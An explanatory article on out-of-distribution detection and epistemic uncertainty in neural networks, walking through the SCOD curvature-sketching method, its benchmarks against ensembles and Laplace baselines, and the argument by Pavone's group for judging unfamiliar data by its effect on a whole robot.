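# Marco Pavone on Out-of-Distribution Detection and Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Networks

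## What makes an input out-of-distribution, and how can a network's uncertainty reveal it?

Marco Pavone is a roboticist who works on autonomous vehicles, aerospace systems and other robots. According to NVIDIA's *Marco Pavone* page, he is a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford, where he heads the Autonomous Systems Laboratory, and a vice president at NVIDIA, where he leads research on autonomous systems and physical AI. He is the last author of two papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are, roughly, inputs unlike the data a model learned from. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduces SCOD, a method that scores how poorly a trained neural network's training data support a given prediction. Rohan Sinha, Apoorva Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View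 on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that roboticists should ask how unfamiliar data affect the whole robot.

### Why a network can be confidently wrong

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. A classifier computes one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. People usually read the largest probability as the network's confidence. Training shapes that probability only where there are examples, so for inputs elsewhere the network still outputs a probability, but one that was never fitted to right answers.

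Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, one of the most widely used families, become arbitrarily confident as inputs move far away in almost every direction. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region its scores are linear functions of the input. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. The scores for different classes then grow at different rates, so the gap between the top score and the rest widens without limit. With two classes, the formula turns a gap of 1 into 73% confidence and a gap of 10 into 99.995%.

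The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not directly cover photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured the effect in a network they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's average confidence was 94.9% on test photographs from the same set, 80.0% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 82.5% on blurred random noise.

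Distance from the training data is only part of the problem; the features a classifier learns also matter. A classifier for cats and dogs must give an airplane one of those two labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that training rewards only features that separate cats from dogs. If the airplane happens to have features the classifier associates with one of the animals, the classifier will label it with confidence, however little it looks like either.

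### Shifted populations and doubtful predictions

There is no agreed definition of what makes data OOD. Sinha and colleagues deal with this by separating two ways of seeing the problem.

The first is distributional shift, a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one that produces the data in use. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, as when engineers train a delivery drone's camera model on daytime images and then fly the drone at night. In a label shift, the answers change in frequency but each kind of thing looks the same as before, as when a pedestrian detector is used in a country with more pedestrians. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes. For example, the drone's actuators wear out, and the same command no longer produces the same motion.

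All of these describe populations, so they suit questions such as how much a model's average error will rise in a new city. They are less useful for the single image in front of the drone, because one image does not have a distribution.

The second view therefore concerns what Sinha and colleagues call functional uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a particular trained model predicts well on a particular input. The model's domain of competence is the set of inputs on which it is reliable. Functional uncertainty can be high even without a distribution shift, because a finite training set may contain few or no examples of inputs that are rare in the training distribution. Conversely, a night-time photograph may come from a shifted distribution and still lie inside the domain of competence if the model predicts well on it. Sinha and colleagues add that competence depends on how the model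 is used, so one could measure it by how well the drone lands or by how close the predicted probabilities are to the true ones.

The second view seems more useful for a robot that has to act on the next image. However, most methods for estimating functional uncertainty look for unfamiliar inputs, and Sinha and colleagues note that these methods generally work only for covariate shifts. They can miss a concept shift, after which the inputs can look ordinary even though the correct answers have changed.

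### Noise and ignorance

A low-confidence prediction can have two different causes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate them with a coin and a word. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and studying the coin more will not help. This uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary. This uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of data and more data could reduce it.

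An OOD detector needs to measure epistemic uncertainty. A blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is ambiguous but familiar, and a detector that flags every low-confidence prediction will flag it. Such a detector can also miss unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data can produce very different softmax probabilities for an OOD input. One network may spread the probability evenly over the classes, while another puts nearly all of it on a single class.

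The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Two classes that overlap when a sensor records one feature may separate cleanly once it records a second, so noise that seemed irreducible can be reducible. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further and call the current use of the two terms incoherent, because researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty through densities, information and variances, which are different quantities. The distinction is still a useful guide to what a detector should look for, but a number labelled "epistemic uncertainty" means little unless one knows which formula produced it.

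### Many weight settings fit the same data

In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about a model's weights. Training produces one setting of the weights, but many others would have fit the same examples about as well. Those examples determine the answer for a new input when all these settings give the same output, but not when their outputs differ.

Suppose a model with two weights predicts a number as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is an ordinary feature of an image and $x_2$ measures glare from street lamps. Every training photograph was taken in daytime, so $x_2$ was always zero. Every value of $w_2$ then gives the same training error, so the error is no guide to the right value. At night $x_2$ is no longer zero, and the prediction depends on $w_2$, which the training data did not constrain.

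Bayesian statistics makes the idea exact. It starts with a prior, a distribution over weights that reflects what seems plausible before seeing data, and updates it into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. The spread of predictions across the posterior measures epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network with millions of weights, so it has to be approximated. SCOD builds on an approximation with three parts.

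The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that gives the change in each output $f_i$ when each weight $w_j$ changes a little:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial w_j}$$

In the two-weight model, the Jacobian is $(x_1, x_2)$. For a daytime photograph with $x_1 = 1$, it is $(1, 0)$, so changing the second weight does not change the output. For a night photograph with glare, it might be $(1, 1)$.

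The Fisher information matrix carries this through to the predicted probabilities. It measures how strongly small changes of the weights alter the distribution that the network predicts for an input:

$$F = J^{\top} F_{\theta}\, J$$

Here $F_{\theta}$ measures how strongly the network's outputs affect that distribution. If the model predicts a number with Gaussian noise of variance 1, $F_{\theta}$ is 1. The daytime photograph's Fisher matrix then has a 1 in the entry for $w_1$ and zeros everywhere else. Adding up these matrices over the training set shows how tightly the data constrain each direction in weight space.

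The Laplace approximation turns that into a posterior. It replaces the true posterior with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on the trained weights $w^*$:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}(w^*, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = H^{-1}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, and $H$, the Hessian, is the curvature of the training loss, including the prior, at $w^*$. The bell curve is narrow where the loss rises steeply, because moving the weights there would spoil the fit, and wide where the loss is flat. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues explain in *Laplace Redux* (2021) that practitioners commonly replace the data's part of the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, because that part can have negative curvature, which can leave no valid bell curve.

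If the training data in the example are 99 daytime photographs, each with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the noise and the prior on each weight have variance 1, then the curvature is 100 for $w_1$ (99 from the data, 1 from the prior) and 1 for $w_2$. The posterior variances are therefore 0.01 and 1. The variance of a prediction, $J\Sigma J^{\top}$, is 0.01 for another daytime photograph and 1.01 for the one with glare. This hundredfold difference would not be visible from the prediction alone.

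The same mechanism limits overconfidence in ReLU networks. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed two-class networks with a Gaussian over the weights. Far from the data, the score still grows with distance, but so does its standard deviation. The corrected confidence depends in effect on the ratio of the two, so it levels off below certainty. A Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough to produce this effect. The proof covers only two classes, and the evidence for more is experimental. A wider prior lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar inputs.

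Laplace's idea dates from the 18th century, and David MacKay brought it to neural networks in 1992. It remains in use because it is post-hoc, meaning it can be applied to a trained network without retraining. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) released new software for it, *laplax*, and *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) extends it to models that connect images with text. Its weakness is the size of the matrix, whose number of entries is the square of the number of weights, so a modest network with a million weights needs a trillion entries. Engineers get round this by ignoring most entries or applying the method only to the last layer, while SCOD compresses the matrix by random projection.

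Li and colleagues doubt that any of this amounts to OOD detection. They argue that as familiar data accumulate, the posterior shrinks towards a single setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They tested this with a Laplace approximation over the last layer of an image classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached the plain network's performance.

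The objection is strong when the data eventually determine every weight. In the two-weight example, daytime photographs never determine $w_2$, and its variance stays at exactly 1 even after a million more of them. Large networks have far more weights than the data can determine, so some combinations of their weights plausibly remain uncertain too. But the objection does hold for inputs from an entirely new class. No setting of a cat-and-dog classifier's weights can label an airplane correctly, and the settings that fit the training data may all give it the same wrong label.

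### Deep ensembles

A more direct way to find out whether other weight settings would disagree is to train several networks and compare their predictions. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train five networks by default and average their predicted probabilities. Each network trains on the full training set, but starts from different random weights and gets the examples in a different order.

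Suppose two such networks classify an image. If both give cat and dog 50% each, the image is probably ambiguous. If one gives 99% cat and the other 99% dog, the average is still 50-50, but their predictions disagree, which suggests missing data. Telling these cases apart requires checking the disagreement as well as the average. The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases. The epistemic part, which is the total minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks, is 0 in the first case and about 0.92 bits in the second.

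According to Mukhoti and colleagues, ensembles have generally performed best among methods that run a network several times per input, but their memory and computing demands are an obstacle to real-life and mobile use. An ensemble of five networks requires five training runs, five stored sets of weights and five computations for every camera frame. It also can't be added to a single network that someone else has already trained. Sharma and colleagues therefore compare SCOD, a post-hoc method, with a five-network ensemble as a benchmark outside that class.

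### Scoring a detector

Researchers usually compare such methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input above a random familiar one. For example, a detector might give three familiar images scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two OOD images scores of 0.4 and 0.8. Of the six possible pairs of one familiar and one OOD image, the OOD image has the higher score in five (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

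In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They used a standard detector that measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. It scored 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had never required features that distinguish dogs from cats.

A detector can also have a respectable AUROC and still perform poorly at the single threshold a robot has to use, because AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. When Hein and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 network's confidence to detect images of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.85. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the detector also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

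## How does SCOD score unfamiliar inputs, and how well does the score work?

SCOD scores an input by how much the network's prediction changes, on average, when the weights vary within the Laplace posterior. Like an ensemble, it measures how much predictions differ between plausible settings of the weights, but it needs only one trained network and a formula.

### Deriving the score

Suppose the weights move from their trained values by a small random amount $dw$. Sharma and colleagues measure the resulting change in the predicted distribution with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For small movements, the Fisher matrix $F_x$ of the input gives this divergence approximately, up to a constant factor, as $dw^{\top} F_x\, dw$. Under the Laplace posterior, $dw$ has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma^*$, so the average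 change is

$$\mathrm{Unc}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[dw^{\top} F_x\, dw\right] = \mathrm{Tr}(F_x \Sigma^*)$$

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a model that predicts one number with noise of variance 1, this is the prediction variance $J\Sigma J^{\top}$ from the street-lamp example. The covariance is

$$\Sigma^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(M F_{\mathcal{D}} + \tfrac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} I\right)^{-1}$$

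Here $M$ is the number of training examples, $F_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average of their Fisher matrices, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is the scale of the prior. The formula gives half the textbook Laplace covariance for a prior with variance $2\varepsilon^2$, so the factors of two do not change the ranking of inputs.

Many Laplace methods draw dozens of weight settings from the posterior, run the network with each and average the predictions. SCOD skips this sampling because the average above has an exact formula. The tradeoff is that SCOD doesn't correct the network's own probabilities and only adds a score alongside them.

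Both matrices in the formula are far too large to store, so Sharma and colleagues rewrite it. The average Fisher matrix has eigenvectors $u_j$, which are directions in weight space, and eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, which say how strongly the predictions on the training data respond to a movement in each direction. The input's own Fisher matrix factors as $L_x L_x^{\top}$, where $L_x$ has one column per output. The score then becomes

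$$\mathrm{Unc}(x) = \varepsilon^2 \|L_x\|^2 - \varepsilon^2 \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + 1/(2M\varepsilon^2)}\, \|L_x^{\top} u_j\|^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The first term is the sensitivity of the prediction to weight changes in all directions. The sum takes away the part of that sensitivity that lies along directions the training data have already fixed. The fraction is close to 1 for a direction with a large eigenvalue and close to 0 for one with a tiny eigenvalue.

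In trained networks the eigenvalues usually fall off quickly, so SCOD keeps only the $k$ largest. The formula subtracts a sum of terms that are never negative, so leaving some out can raise the score but not lower it. Sharma and colleagues consider it safer to err in this direction in safety-critical settings. This is only limited reassurance, because leaving terms out also raises the scores of familiar inputs, and a detector is useful only if familiar and unfamiliar inputs score differently. The argument also assumes exact eigenvectors, whereas SCOD uses estimates.

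### What the score responds to

Take a linear model with two weights, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, noise of variance 1 and a prior scale of 1. All 100 training inputs are $(1, 0)$. The average Fisher matrix then has one nonzero eigenvalue, $\lambda_1 = 1$, in the direction of the first weight. The constant $1/(2M\varepsilon^2)$ is 0.005, so the fraction is $1/1.005$, or about 0.995, and

$$\mathrm{Unc}(x) = |x|^2 - 0.995\,x_1^2$$

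The training input $(1, 0)$ scores 0.005. The input $(0, 1)$ scores 1 because its output depends only on the second weight, about which the data contain no information. The input $(0.6, 0.8)$ lies between these two and scores 0.64. But $(10, 0)$ scores only 0.50, although it is more than six times as far from the training data as $(0, 1)$.

The score measures whether the training data determine the prediction, not how far the input is from those data. The score for $(10, 0)$ is right if the true relation is linear, because 100 examples have fixed $w_1$ well and the model only has to multiply it by ten. If the relation bends somewhere between 1 and 10, the prediction may be badly wrong and the score will not reflect it, because SCOD assumes the form of the model is correct and measures only uncertainty about its weights.

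When a yes/no classifier gives "yes" the probability $p$, the Fisher matrix and the score both contain the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Sharma and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but the formula implies that an overconfident output of 0.99 lowers the score by a factor of 25, compared with an output of 0.5, when a high score is most needed. The effect should be worse far from the data. In a two-class ReLU network, the probability approaches certainty exponentially fast as an input grows, while the squared sensitivity to the weights grows only polynomially, so the score should fall towards zero.

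*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a related detector that measures curvature with respect to a network's internal features. When those features are large, the softmax probabilities saturate and the curvature vanishes. Rescaling the features raised the detector's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.897 to 0.925, so saturation weakens detection on ordinary image benchmarks but does not prevent it. Park and colleagues also found that curvature was on average about seven times higher for mildly unfamiliar images than for familiar CIFAR-10 photographs, so most unfamiliar images evidently do not saturate the output.

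### Sketching a matrix too large to store

TaxiNet shows why SCOD needs to compress the Fisher matrix. Boeing developed this network to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway centreline, using images from a wing-mounted camera. It has 11,177,538 weights, so its full Fisher matrix has about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ entries, or roughly 500 terabytes at four bytes each. SCOD compresses such a matrix with a random projection, a technique called matrix sketching.

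Multiplying a matrix by a random vector produces a random mixture of its eigenvectors, dominated by those with large eigenvalues. A few dozen such mixtures are enough to recover the top eigenvectors. The number of mixtures, $T$, depends on the number of eigenvectors wanted, $k$, and hardly at all on the size of the matrix. Sharma and colleagues follow a standard recommendation of $T = 6k + 4$. For TaxiNet they used $k = 7$ and $T = 46$, so the sketch held about 514 million numbers, or 2 gigabytes.

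The offline stage takes one pass over the training data. For each example, the software computes $L_x$, multiplies it by the random matrices, adds the result to a running total and discards $L_x$. A running total works because the sketch of a sum equals the sum of the sketches. The software then extracts the top $k$ eigenvectors and eigenvalues from the final total. For TaxiNet's 30,000 training images, this took less than 30 minutes on a desktop graphics card.

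The network makes its prediction for a new input as usual. The software then runs a backward pass (the computation that training uses to obtain derivatives) for each output, compares the resulting derivatives with the $k$ stored directions and evaluates the formula. TaxiNet, which has two outputs, needs two backward passes, while a classifier with a thousand classes needs a thousand.

### The 2021 tests

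Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on three networks that predict numbers and three that predict classes:

- Wine: a network that rates red wines from their chemistry, tested on white wines.
- Rotated MNIST: a network that estimates the rotation of a handwritten 2, tested on other angles and other digits.
- TaxiNet: trained on simulated images of a clear morning, tested on clouds, afternoons and evenings.
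- Binary MNIST: a classifier for the digits 0 and 1, tested on other digits and pictures of clothes.
- MNIST: a classifier for the digits 0 to 4, tested on 5 to 9 and clothes.
- CIFAR-10: five outputs of a ready-made photograph classifier, tested on small pictures from another collection.

Besides the five-network ensemble, the baselines included two post-hoc methods, Local Ensembles and KFAC Laplace. Local Ensembles finds the directions in weight space in which the training loss curves most, then scores an input by how sensitive the network's output is to weight changes in all other directions. KFAC Laplace treats each layer's weights as independent of the other layers', then samples weight settings and combines their predictions. The simplest baseline is the entropy of the network's output, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. It gives no information for a network that predicts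 only a number.

The table gives AUROC, with the time per input in milliseconds in brackets.

| Test | SCOD | SCOD, last layers only | Five-network ensemble | Local Ensembles | KFAC Laplace | Plain output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.966 (1.2) | 0.963 (1.0) | 0.870 (2.0) | 0.933 (1.0) | 0.945 (6.2) | 0.500 (0.2) |
| Rotated MNIST | 0.909 (1.9) | 0.952 (1.2) | 0.788 (3.8) | 0.677 (1.7) | 0.779 (11.7) | 0.500 (0.5) |
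| TaxiNet | 0.995 (18) | 1.000 (7) | 1.000 (31) | 0.842 (14) | 0.994 (107) | 0.500 (2) |
| Binary MNIST | 0.983 (1.7) | 0.985 (1.2) | 0.982 (3.3) | 0.974 (3.1) | 0.972 (9.6) | 0.972 (0.5) |
| MNIST | 0.963 (6.1) | 0.964 (4.3) | 0.965 (3.2) | 0.957 (6.3) | 0.957 (9.6) | 0.958 (0.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.908 (141) | 0.932 (57) | not tested | 0.919 (152) | 0.920 (840) | 0.922 (11) |

SCOD does best when the network predicts a number. It clearly beat the ensemble on Wine and Rotated MNIST and nearly matched it on TaxiNet. On both digit classifiers, its lead over plain output entropy was about 0.01 or less. On CIFAR-10, the full version lost to plain entropy. The last-layer version beat entropy on AUROC but scored lower on AUPR (0.905 against 0.917), a second measure that depends on how many of the flagged inputs are unfamiliar. It also took five times as long. These tests therefore give little reason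 to use SCOD for classifiers.

SCOD's speed advantage over the ensemble also depends on the number of outputs. SCOD took about 60% of the ensemble's time on TaxiNet, but nearly twice as long on MNIST, where it ran five backward passes per image.

Restricting SCOD to the last layers often helped, perhaps because early layers detect generic patterns that occur in almost any image. But in further tests on the CIFAR-10 network, the best cut-off varied with the kind of unfamiliar data. The final layer alone worked best for images from the five classes that Sharma and colleagues had set aside. For house numbers and the other picture collection, the best choice was somewhere between the final layer and the whole network. An engineer who does not know in advance what the robot will meet therefore cannot choose the cut-off reliably.

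In all these tests, an input counts as OOD because of where it came from. Another TaxiNet test used the network's error instead, which is closer to measuring whether the input lies inside the network's domain of competence. Sharma and colleagues took a network trained only on morning images, tested it on images from a whole clear day, and labelled an image OOD if the network's error on it exceeded a threshold. The images differed mostly in their shadows. SCOD's AUROC was again very high, about equal to the ensemble's and higher than that of every other post-hoc method. This is probably the paper's most relevant result for robotics, but it comes from one network in one flight simulator.

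### A comparison by outsiders

In *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) tested SCOD against their own method. They identify memory as SCOD's main weakness. Each eigenvector has one entry per network weight, so storing $k$ of them takes as much memory as $k$ copies of the network. SCOD uses sketching to find the eigenvectors but stores them at full length. Sketched Lanczos finds them one at a time with the Lanczos algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, and compresses each one before storing it.

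Miani and colleagues limited each method to the memory needed to store three copies of the network's weights, so SCOD could keep only three directions (rank 3). Sketched Lanczos compressed each direction to 1,000 numbers, so it could keep 132 of them in a network of 44,426 weights trained on pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST). When the unfamiliar inputs were handwritten digits, SCOD's AUROC was 0.84 and Sketched Lanczos's was 0.94. With enough memory for ten copies, SCOD's AUROC rose to 0.89 and Sketched Lanczos's to 0.95, so low rank explains part of the gap.

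The comparison puts SCOD at a disadvantage by using a lower rank than Sharma and colleagues, who used ranks from 7 to 100. It also favors SCOD by counting only the memory needed to score new inputs. This leaves out the offline sketch, which for rank 3 takes as much memory as 22 copies of the weights under the standard recommendation.

The gap was smaller in other tests. For a network trained on photographs of faces and tested on photographs of food, SCOD scored 0.94 against 0.95, and an ensemble of three networks scored 0.88. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, SCOD scored 0.68 against 0.76, and the ensemble scored 0.46. Miani and colleagues call SCOD a strong baseline in some settings, and these results support that description.

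SCOD did worst on a small network of about 16,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits and tested on clothes. It scored 0.27, worse than guessing, because it usually rated the clothes as more familiar than the digits. Low rank is not the main reason, since Sketched Lanczos scored 0.26 with 45 directions, and a budget of ten copies hardly helped either method. Yet a much cruder Laplace approximation, which keeps one variance per weight and ignores correlations, scored 0.94. The first term of the formula may be one cause. If the stored directions account for little of an input's sensitivity, the score is mostly the input's overall sensitivity, which may be small for some unfamiliar inputs.

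Miani and colleagues could not run SCOD on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The exact version of SCOD needs the full Jacobian, with one row per output, which for their network of 197 million weights comes to about 200 billion numbers. Sharma and colleagues mention that one could instead estimate the Fisher matrix from randomly sampled outputs, but they used the exact matrix in all their experiments.

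In an appendix, Miani and colleagues note that SCOD and Local Ensembles compute almost the same thing. Local Ensembles subtracts each stored direction completely, while SCOD subtracts only the fraction $\lambda_j/(\lambda_j + 1/(2M\varepsilon^2))$ of it. Sharma and colleagues had found that changing the prior scale, which changes this fraction, made little difference, so the two methods should perform about equally well. In the 2024 tests they mostly did, with 0.84 for SCOD and 0.80 for Local Ensembles on the network trained on clothes. It is unclear why the gap was so much larger in 2021, when SCOD scored 0.909 on Rotated MNIST and Local Ensembles scored 0.677.

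Sharma and colleagues suggest that Local Ensembles did worse because it estimated curvature on small random batches of data. That may be true for TaxiNet, but on Rotated MNIST they gave Local Ensembles the whole training set and the same rank as SCOD. Local Ensembles used the Hessian there and SCOD used the Fisher matrix, but Miani and colleagues tried Local Ensembles with both and found little difference, so the size of SCOD's lead in 2021 remains unexplained.

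### Later tests

Park and colleagues listed SCOD among the curvature methods that are still too demanding for real-time use, but did not include it in their experiments. Yun and Azizan (2025) tested it against a five-network ensemble in *ATOM-CBF*. Azizan also co-authored the SCOD paper. In their main simulation, a small racing car used a laser scanner and a neural network to estimate its distance and angle to an obstacle. They trained the network on small round obstacles and then tested it on large squares, triangles and stars. SCOD's AUROC was 0.956 and the ensemble's was 0.997. In a second simulation, with a four-legged robot and camera images, both exceeded 0.99.

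Yun and Azizan also used the scores to steer the car. They multiplied each score by a constant, fitted on familiar data, to get a margin of error for the network's estimates, and a safety filter kept the car further from the obstacle when the margin was wide. The car crashed in 18% of 1,000 runs without a margin, and in none with margins from either SCOD or the ensemble. But the ensemble's margins were so wide that the car got stuck in 66% of runs, whereas with SCOD it reached its goal in 96%.

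SCOD's margins were nevertheless poor error bars. They contained the true distance to the obstacle only 21% of the time, compared with 70% for the ensemble. The good driving also depended on removing outliers from the data used to fit the constant; with the outliers left in, the car reached its goal in only 28% of runs. SCOD's score ranked inputs well by unfamiliarity in this test, but its size did not reliably indicate how wrong the network was.

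## Why did Pavone's group argue for judging unfamiliar data by its effect on the whole robot?

SCOD rates how well the training data support a prediction, regardless of how the robot uses it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their 2021 paper, listing fitting OOD detection to "the downstream control task" as future work. The next year, Sharma and Pavone took up the problem with Rohan Sinha and six others in their position paper on OOD data in robotics.

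### From one model to the whole robot

Sinha and colleagues start by noting that OOD data has no agreed definition. People often use the term as a catch-all after a model has failed, which does not help a robot that needs a warning beforehand. The group asks what a roboticist needs to know rather than proposing a better definition.

Machine learning researchers usually test a model on independent inputs and count its errors. On a robot, the model is part of a feedback loop in which its prediction influences an action, and the action changes what the camera records next. Another component may correct an error, or the error may grow.

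Errors of the same size can also have different consequences. A delivery drone is less likely to collide with something if its camera network misses an unfamiliar species of bird far away than if it misses a nearby tree. The consequences also depend on speed. A drone that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the network misses a tree 41 metres ahead in one image, the drone has flown 2 metres by the next image a tenth of a second later and can no longer stop in time. At 5 metres per second it needs only 2.5 metres to stop, so the same miss is harmless. SCOD would give the image the same score at both speeds.

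Sinha and colleagues conclude that roboticists should judge the competence of the whole system by studying how OOD data affect the full autonomy stack (the chain of perception, prediction, planning and control software). They also recommend using the rest of the stack to limit the damage when one model fails.

The paper is best read as an argument about research priorities. Sinha and colleagues say it is neither an algorithmic contribution nor a comprehensive survey, and it contains no experiment. They tie competence to a measure of performance, possibly a downstream one, but do not formally define system-level competence.

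### Six questions on three timescales

Sinha and colleagues set out those priorities as six research questions and illustrated them with two imagined robots. One is a delivery drone with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. The other is a household robot arm with a single network that turns observations directly into actions.

Two questions concern decisions in real time. The first is whether a robot can use information from its whole stack to detect that a decision system will perform poorly before it fails. Estimating the model's functional uncertainty is only a first step, because engineers also need to know how that uncertainty affects decisions. The second is how to design decision-making that can handle an alarm from such a runtime monitor. A robot must always do something, so it needs a fallback that doesn't create a new hazard. A drone that lands because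 its vision is unreliable should not land on a busy road. The manipulator can decline to pick up an unfamiliar object, or compare its planned grasp with one from a classical algorithm.

The third question is how to handle inputs that are correlated over time, at the scale of a whole trip or task. Engineers train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips, but a single trip may take place entirely in rain, so errors can come in runs. If a network misses an object in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, it misses the object in five consecutive images once in 100,000 sequences. If fog raises the rate to 90%, this happens 59% of the time. A monitor has to distinguish such persistent failure from the occasional miss that a robot can tolerate.

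The fourth question is whether a robot can avoid conditions that differ from its training data, since its own actions cause some of them. For example, engineers might model how other aircraft and people react to a drone using data collected while it flew slowly and cautiously. If the drone then flies aggressively, the others may react differently and the model may become dangerously inaccurate. A planner that could identify where its models are accurate could avoid such manoeuvres, and the robot would need its fallbacks less often.

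The last two questions concern the months or years over which engineers deploy and retrain robots. The fifth is how to use data from operation to improve the models. Adding the data to the training set may not be enough, because rare failures have little effect on average performance. A manipulator trained on ten household tasks might get worse at sweeping while its average improves, which would be a problem for an owner who mostly uses it to sweep. Sinha and colleagues suggest training for consistently good performance across tasks instead.

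The sixth question is which data to keep and label. A small drone cannot store everything, and saving data only after accidents would collect very little, because a reliable system rarely fails even when its components often make errors. Model-level scores are directly useful for this choice because the most informative inputs to label are those on which the model is most uncertain.

Sinha and colleagues also call for shared benchmarks with held-out scenarios that resemble the failures a mature robot would run into in varied real use. Robotics experiments often rely on cruder changes, such as testing a highway planner on a roundabout, turning day into night or swapping cups for bowls. Held-out scenarios seem important because a researcher who chooses the change also knows what the detector has to find.

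### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

A group of French safety researchers reached a related conclusion at about the same time. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's real job is to catch a model's wrong predictions. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

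Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the right one. An input outside this set is "out of model scope". This definition is precise, while that of OOD is not. For example, their image classifier was 93.7% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, 80.4% when they brightened the photographs by a factor of two and 37.9% at a factor of four. Each answer is either right or wrong, but the data don't determine the factor at which a photograph becomes OOD.

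Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar sets and tested two network architectures, for a total of 54 cases. They knew which collection every image came from, so they could simulate a detector that always classified images correctly as familiar or unfamiliar. In the 18 cases with entirely new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The missed errors were on familiar images, which a perfect OOD detector accepts by design. The detector did worse on blurred, brightened or maliciously altered images, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

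The 93% figure depends on the mix of images. A classifier with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar photographs. If the test adds 10,000 photographs of new classes, all of which the classifier gets wrong, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If the test adds only 100, the detector catches 100 of 730, or 14%. On a robot that spends most of its time in familiar surroundings, the detector may therefore miss a much larger share of errors than the published figure suggests.

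Which monitor looks best also depends on what it is meant to detect. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the one that caught the largest share of errors did not stand out at detecting OOD images. Only one of SCOD's 2021 tests, the error-based one on TaxiNet, measured what Guérin and colleagues recommend.

However, their proposal measures only the model's errors, not their effect on the whole robot. It counts a missed bird and a missed tree as one error each, so it addresses only part of the concern that Sinha and colleagues raise.

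Guérin has since co-written a more conciliatory proposal, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors treat three checks as complementary: whether the system is operating in the conditions engineers designed it for, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the model shows signs of failing. They apply the scheme to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

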